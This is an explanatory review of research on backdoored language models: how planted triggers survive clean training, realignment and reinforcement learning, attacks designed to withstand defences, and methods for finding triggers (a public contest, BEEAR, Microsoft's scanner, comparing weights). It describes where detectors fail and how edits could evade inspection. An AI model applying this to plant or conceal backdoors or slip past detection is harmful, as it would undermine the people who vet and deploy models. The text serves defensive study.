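Souly and colleagues studied how long the backdoor lasted in the Pythia model that switched from English to German after the trigger. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they stopped adding poison and continued ordinary pretraining for at least 1,700 steps, which is about 3.6 billion tokens, or a little over 1% of Pythia's full pretraining. The success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread over the batches, but not in a simple way. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases to compare, the researchers draw no general rule.

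In a related run, the backdoor weakened roughly logarithmically during clean training, so each further step removed less of it. On such a curve, a backdoor loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. In the same run, triggers similar to the real one sometimes set off the backdoor just after the poisoning. Clean training quickly stopped this while the real trigger still worked, which would have made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

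Enough clean training can also remove a jailbreak backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with harmless examples. After about 100,000 of these, the attack success rate was near zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The harmless examples included no refusals of harmful requests, so the backdoor faded without training aimed at it. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the average success rate was 84% after training on 100 harmless examples.

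In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found that training on an unrelated task weakened a backdoor but did not remove it. The trigger was the length of the input, and it made the model reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. They planted the backdoor while fine-tuning the model on programming tasks, then fine-tuned it again to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor before the news training, so the user would have had no reason to suspect one.

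A length trigger differs from a rare-word trigger because ordinary data contains long inputs whose correct answers contradict the backdoor. Wen and colleagues measured how much such examples weaken the attack by adding them to a news classifier's poisoned training set. With 100 of them, the attack still succeeded 94.9% of the time when any input above a certain length was a trigger, but only 78.1% of the time when the trigger was one exact length. Some news articles in the later training were probably also long enough to act as counterexamples, which may have contributed to the fall to 40%. The test provides little evidence about jailbreak backdoors because the target was different and the later training had nothing to do with safety.

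### A stand-in for safety training

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on it as inconclusive. They tested a substitute in which German answers stood for harmful ones. The "safety" examples were German questions with English answers, and none contained the trigger.

The researchers had poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and 100 of these examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. They had poisoned Pythia during continued pretraining, and 2,000 examples brought its rate close to zero, with or without instruction tuning first. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's service changes only a small number of weights, which would make a backdoor planted through it easier to remove.

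The substitute probably made the backdoor easier to remove than real realignment would. A model normally answers a German question in German, so every example trained a new behaviour and pushed the model strongly away from the target behaviour. Realignment would not push as strongly on a poisoned chat model that already refuses ordinary harmful requests. The substitute is more like safety training after pretraining, when the model has not yet learned to refuse. In that setting, its result agrees with the failure of Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor.

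### Commands planted in pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the backdoor made the model run one fixed command chosen by the attacker. It survived clean training up to and including reinforcement learning. All three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger ones did not see more poisoned documents. The table gives the results after all the later training, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

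| Parameters | Trigger made of ordinary text | Trigger made of a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a request counts as a success if the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every request were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt and 10.5% to about 0.3%. Repeated attempts are realistic for an agent that many people use all day, but these figures are not comparable with single-attempt success rates. The effect is real, because unpoisoned models never issued the command and poisoned ones almost never did without the trigger.

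This backdoor had a low success rate after pretraining alone, because the model had not yet learned the format in which it would later receive its tasks. The backdoor appeared once instruction tuning taught the model that format, and the later stages changed little. For the largest model and the trigger made of ordinary text, the success rate was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning and preference training included safety examples, but these taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which is not directly related to running a particular command.

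Little of the backdoor remained at lower poisoning rates. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the success rate was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The 0.0005% rate meant 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The number of poisoned documents that can plant a simple backdoor in a pretrained model may therefore be far too small for a more complicated one to remain useful in a finished agent. The researchers limit their claim to fixed outputs and leave open whether behaviour that adapts to the situation would last as well.

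### Jailbreak backdoors made to survive realignment

The strongest evidence for persistence comes from attackers who control the fine-tuning and prepare the backdoor to withstand later defences. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, planted such a backdoor in eight chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 93.9% before any defence was applied, so this figure doesn't measure how long the backdoor lasts.

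They then tested seven defences, six that try to remove or suppress a backdoor and one that tries to detect triggered inputs. The table compares the new backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B with a conventional one and with an earlier design by Cao and colleagues that was also meant to last. Each figure is the share of 208 triggered harmful requests that the model answered.

| Defence | Conventional | Cao and colleagues | New design |
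|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| Realignment | 0.0% | 14.4% | 98.1% |
| Retraining against shifts in the model's internal state | 0.5% | 3.8% | 97.6% |
| Retraining for consistency between layers | 7.2% | 75.5% | 96.6% |
| Deleting the least important weights | 74.0% | 85.6% | 100.0% |
| Changing how the model selects its next token | 88.5% | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 97.1% | 96.2% | 99.5% |

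Realignment completely removed the conventional backdoor, even though the defenders did not know the trigger. The safety data also had little to correct, because the model had complied with only 3.4% of harmful requests without the trigger. Safety training can therefore remove a backdoor that its data never triggers. If the backdoor was not built to survive retraining, changing the weights it shares with the model's other behavior can be enough.

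The same realignment had almost no effect on the new design. A high success rate before realignment does not mean a backdoor will survive it. When the researchers left out one part of their method, the backdoor worked 96.2% of the time before realignment and 0% afterwards. A developer therefore learns little about whether safety training removes backdoors by testing it only on ordinary ones.

More realignment eventually worked. The attack's success rate was 98.1% after three passes over the safety data, 85.6% after five and 4.3% after seven. The model also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 47.2% to 42.3% after three passes, which did not weaken the backdoor, and to 38.1% after seven. A better mixture of training data might reduce this loss. The attack withstands all seven defences at the settings used in the main comparison, but a defender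 who accepts a worse model can remove the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the poisoned Llama 2 model that Rando and Tramèr had released without reporting an attack success rate. With the trigger, the model answered 26.9% of harmful requests before realignment and 28.8% after. That is a difference of about four requests out of 208, so realignment had no clear effect. The backdoor planted through human feedback was much weaker on this test than those planted by fine-tuning, but unlike the conventional one, it did not disappear after realignment.

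### Stage, training and target compared

The studies differ in when the attacker acted, what training followed and what the trigger was supposed to do. The table leaves out the slanted beliefs, which had no trigger.

| Study | Planted in | Later training | Target behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yiming Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Supervised and preference training, including safety | Gibberish | Survived, up to 100% |
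| Yiming Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | The same | Repeating the prompt | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Yiming Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | The same | Compliance with harmful requests | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Souly and colleagues | Continued pretraining | More clean pretraining | Switch to German | Declined slowly |
| Souly and colleagues | Continued pretraining | Stand-in for safety training | Switch to German | Near zero |
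| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 100,000 harmless examples | Compliance with harmful requests | Near zero |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining | Instruction tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Running a fixed command | 10.5% or 92.7% at 4 billion parameters, in 32 attempts |
| Wen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | News classification | Revealing the system prompt | About 40% |
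| Haichuan Zhang and colleagues, conventional backdoor | Fine-tuning | Realignment | Compliance with harmful requests | Fell from 95.2% to 0% |
| Haichuan Zhang and colleagues, new design | Fine-tuning | Realignment | Compliance with harmful requests | 98.6% before, 98.1% after |

The pretraining backdoors that survived safety training made the model do something unrelated to refusing, such as writing gibberish or running a command. The jailbreak backdoor, which safety training directly opposes, caused no measurable rise in unsafe answers after that training. This fits the idea that a stronger refusal signal can overcome a trigger, but the evidence comes from one study of undertrained models.

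Haichuan Zhang's team put two backdoors through realignment, using the same model, target behaviour and later training for both. The target behaviour therefore can't explain why the results differed, but the attacker's preparation can, because it was different for each backdoor. That kind of preparation requires control over the model's training. A supplier of weights has this control, but publishing a web page doesn't provide it. The evidence that a jailbreak backdoor can outlast safety training is therefore strong for downloaded models and weak for poisoned web data.

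The evidence that larger models keep their backdoors longer is also mixed. The January 2024 finding, the rising success rates for planted commands up to 4 billion parameters, and the attack that extracts the prompt all suggest that they do. Jailbreak backdoors show no such trend. The new design kept a success rate above 85% after realignment in all eight models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so size could have made little difference. The one attempt to plant a jailbreak backdoor in pretraining failed at every size.

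## 2024 to 2026: finding hidden triggers in trained models

Safety training removes some backdoors but leaves others almost untouched, so people who download a model want to know beforehand whether it contains one. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, and only the attacker knows the trigger that would expose it. *Lethe* (2025) explains that the trigger may be a fixed string, several words in different places, a topic or a style of writing.

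Finding a hidden trigger is much easier in a classifier. For each label, a defender can search for a small change that makes the classifier assign that label to every input, so a road-sign network with three categories needs only three searches. If one label requires an unusually small change, it is probably the attacker's target, and the change probably resembles the trigger. The search is easier still with images, because pixel values can change gradually and each step shows whether the search is getting closer.

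Text consists of separate tokens, so there is no gradual path from one word to another. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which gives

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

possible strings of five tokens. Trying a million of them every second would take about a billion years. Cleverer search methods avoid trying them all, but they need a known target to aim at. A classifier has a short list of labels to aim at, whereas a jailbreak backdoor produces a different answer to every request, and a backdoor with some other purpose may not affect refusals at all.

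### A contest to find planted triggers

In 2024, Rando and colleagues held a public contest to test how well such searches worked. They gave entrants five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, each poisoned through human feedback with a different trigger. For each model, entrants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make the answers as harmful as possible when added to the end of every question. The string could not contain instructions of its own or make the model repeat one harmful answer each time.

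A reward model trained on unpoisoned data scored the answers to about 2,300 test questions that the entrants had not seen. Lower scores meant more harmful answers. The organisers averaged the scores for each model and added up the five averages.

| String added to the questions | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-best entry | −20.4 |
| Second-best entry | −29.7 |
| Best entry | −33.4 |
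| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

The best entry closed 91% of the score gap between no trigger and the planted triggers, and the runner-up closed 84%. The runner-up found one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. Five of the 12 entries did not score below zero.

A low score doesn't prove that an entrant found the backdoor. For one model, the winning team's string scored −7.1, lower than the planted trigger's −5.2, and the two had no token in common. The team's string may have been an ordinary jailbreak. The models' scores were also easy to lower. In the organisers' own trials, random strings lowered one model's average from 2.8 to −0.5.

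The entrants knew far more than a real defender would. They knew that every model had a backdoor, and they knew where the trigger went and roughly how long it was. A month before the deadline, the organisers also revealed that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English.

The entrants' greatest advantage was having five models built from the same original. Inside a language model, each token has its own list of numbers, called an embedding. The tokens of a trigger occur unusually often in the poisoned data, so their embeddings should change more than those of other tokens. The top two entries measured this by comparing the models:

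distance for token i = ‖vᵢ(model A) − vᵢ(model B)‖

where vᵢ is the token's embedding. The winners kept only the tokens that were among the 1,000 most different in every comparison with another model. For four of the five models, this left between 33 and 62 candidates. Even with 62, there are only about 916 million strings of five tokens, few enough for a random search guided by the reward model to work.

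Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several such models, each trained on different poisoned data. The third-placed team covered 65% of the distance without comparing the models, so its result is probably a better guide to what a defender could do. However, its search still used sample answers from another model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned, and it found almost nothing for the fifth model.

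### Removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) looks for the trigger's effect inside the model instead of searching for the trigger itself. It assumes a defender who has the weights but no clean copy of the model, no poisoned examples and no information about the trigger. The defender must still specify which behaviours are wanted and which are not.

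Adding the trigger to a request moved a backdoored model's internal state in roughly the same direction, whatever the request was. Refusals are similarly controlled by a single direction. If the trigger always has about the same effect, a defender can imitate it by adding one fixed shift to the internal state.

BEEAR alternates between finding such a shift and training the model to resist it. While the weights stay fixed, the defender searches for the shift δ that does most to make the model begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure" instead of refusing:

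δ* = the δ that minimises the average of L("Sure"; x, δ) − L(refusal; x, δ)

Here x is a harmful request, and L is the loss for the answer named in the brackets. With this shift in place, the defender then changes the weights θ so that the model refuses anyway and still handles ordinary questions well:

θ* = the θ that minimises average L(refusal; x, δ*) + average L(good answer; ordinary question)

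The defender then looks for a new shift in the changed model and repeats the process. Like an image trigger, a shift is a list of numbers that can change gradually, which makes it easier to search for.

Zeng and colleagues applied the shift at the ninth of 32 layers, using 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. They tested eight backdoored models. The first seven rows of the table show the share of 120 new harmful requests, with the trigger added, that received an answer GPT-4 judged fully harmful. The last row counts insecure programs.

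| How the backdoor was planted, and its trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 12 tokens at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning, 2 tokens at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 12 tokens at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 2 tokens at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning, 60 tokens at both ends | 81.7% | 0% |
| Human feedback, first contest model | 95.0% | 0.8% |
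| Human feedback, fifth contest model | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning for insecure code, the year | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Even before the treatment, the first seven models gave fully harmful answers to at most 2.5% of the requests without the trigger, so they had real backdoors rather than a general loss of safety. The 0.8% in the two contest rows is one answer out of 120.

The result for insecure code is much weaker evidence. If the treated model still wrote insecure code on 15% of tasks, it would have about a 6% chance of producing no insecure programs in a test of 17 tasks. The defenders also took their examples of unwanted behaviour from the attacker's collection of insecure code, which a real defender would not have, whereas for the jailbreak backdoors they needed only the word "Sure".

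Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a search for trigger tokens. When the search used the trigger's correct length and position, it reduced the first model's rate to 3.3%, slightly better than BEEAR, but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. When the trigger was at the start and the search was run at the end, 71.7% of triggered requests still got fully harmful answers.

All eight models scored at least as well on a test of chat quality after BEEAR as before it. But planting the backdoors had already damaged some of them. One scored 3.62 out of 10 before BEEAR and 4.23 afterwards, while the original model could reach 6.37. The test is also a limited measure of reasoning and other advanced skills.

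BEEAR doesn't show whether the model had a backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the attack success rate has fallen, so Zeng and colleagues stop the procedure when chat quality levels off. They also warn that the procedure may not work if the attacker's aim is very different from what the defender guards against. For example, a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests more firmly might still insert the attacker's web address into harmless answers.

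They did not test an attacker who prepares for the defence. Haichuan Zhang's team later tested such an attacker against a defence of the same kind, and the backdoor survived almost intact.

### Microsoft's scanner

Finding the trigger would give the defender proof of a backdoor, because anyone could then test the model with and without it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that tries to find the trigger. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The backdoored models they studied had memorised the poisoned examples better than the rest of that data.

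The scanner first extracts this memorised text. In a chat model's training data, a special marker comes before each user message. Given only that marker, the model writes the kind of message that followed it in training. Backdoored models often reproduced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the target behaviour.

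The scanner then looks for recurring strings, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short sequences of characters that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The strings from the largest group become the candidates, which gives the scanner a manageable list to test instead of every possible string.

Next, it cuts the candidates into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

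score = w₁A + w₂H + w₃B

The w's are weights the researchers chose. A measures attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so little attention runs from the prompt to the trigger and A is low.

H is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. It is 4.6 for 100 equally likely tokens and zero when only one token is possible, so a trigger that forces a fixed sentence makes H very low. B is the logarithm of the probability that the model would still give its usual answer, scaled for vocabulary size, and it falls when the candidate trigger makes that answer unlikely. A real trigger should lower all three terms.

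Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring pieces on 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a piece makes the answers to these unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

### How far to trust the detection rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that repeated one hostile sentence when triggered. It detected 36 (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 models without a backdoor. In a harder test, it detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. For one of those five, it found a string that did not resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

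Two of the five misses in the main test happened because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner returned a piece of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger, which might still have made a person reading the result suspicious.

The 41 models are a narrow sample because they all had the same trigger and target sentence. The researchers made 39 of them by fine-tuning on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, which gave each model about 1,300 chances to memorise the trigger. A model poisoned as lightly as those of Tan and colleagues or Souly and colleagues might leak much less.

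Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 5%, all 13 would pass about half the time. On a website with 100,000 models, a 5% rate would mean 5,000 false alarms.

The scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger. In the smallest model, just one token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could draw harmful answers from backdoored models. But an attacker can make a trigger more precise, and similar triggers seldom activated Souly and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor.

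According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), its scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company offers only as an online service. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that their method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour. The extraction does not, but they used different score weights and a different final test for fixed sentences than for insecure code. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to guess which kinds of behaviour to test for.

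The paper does not test jailbreak backdoors, and the published scanner would probably miss them. Its final test uses harmless questions, which a safety-trained model answers with or without a jailbreak trigger. The extraction might still work, and a defender could then try the candidate triggers on harmful requests and count the refusals.

Triggers that are not fixed strings are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simplified version of the extraction on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test covered only the extraction and varied fewer settings than the full scanner does, but it suggests that the scanner would get little useful text from this step.

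Signals inside the model might help where extraction fails. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, although some of these features did not control the switch. The researchers already knew the triggers, so the study does not show that a defender could use such features to find an unknown one.

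### Comparing a model with its original

An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples for a scanner to extract. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described such an attack, called Lazarus, which changed fewer than ten neurons. They concluded that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas these edits change a few weights a lot, so a defender who has both versions can tell the two apart.

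The researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to inspect the weights. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave no detection or false-positive rates. He adds that catching experimental edits is not evidence that inspection would work against an attacker who designs edits to evade it.

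The comparison works only if the defender can obtain the original and has reason to trust it. If poisoned pretraining data put a backdoor into the original, the two versions will match. If an attacker planted it by fine-tuning, the changes may be as widely spread as those from legitimate training. Users therefore need to know who trained a model and whether anyone has changed it since. Microsoft is working on cryptographic signatures for this purpose, according to the Russian news site iXBT (*Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах*, 2026). A signature can show that a file is the one its publisher released, which users of the Caffe Model Zoo often couldn't check in 2017.

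### Evidence from outside research

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft had not seen any attackers using Lazarus. This is one company's observation of one technique, but there also appears to be no public, confirmed case of an attacker using a jailbreak backdoor against a deployed model. Backdoored models are available for download, but the known examples are research material, including the five contest models, the Gaperon models and two openly labelled models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned.

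The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. A successful backdoor stays hidden from everyone except the attacker, and outsiders cannot scan the weights of most commercial models.

There is also reason to expect few attacks of this kind so far. Someone who wants harmful answers from an open model doesn't need a trigger, because they can download the model and remove its refusals with a little fine-tuning, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama 2. A jailbreak backdoor is mainly useful when somebody else runs the model and the attacker can only send it requests. To plant one in such a model, the attacker has to get poisoned data or altered weights past the company that runs it, and an ordinary jailbreak may be much less work.
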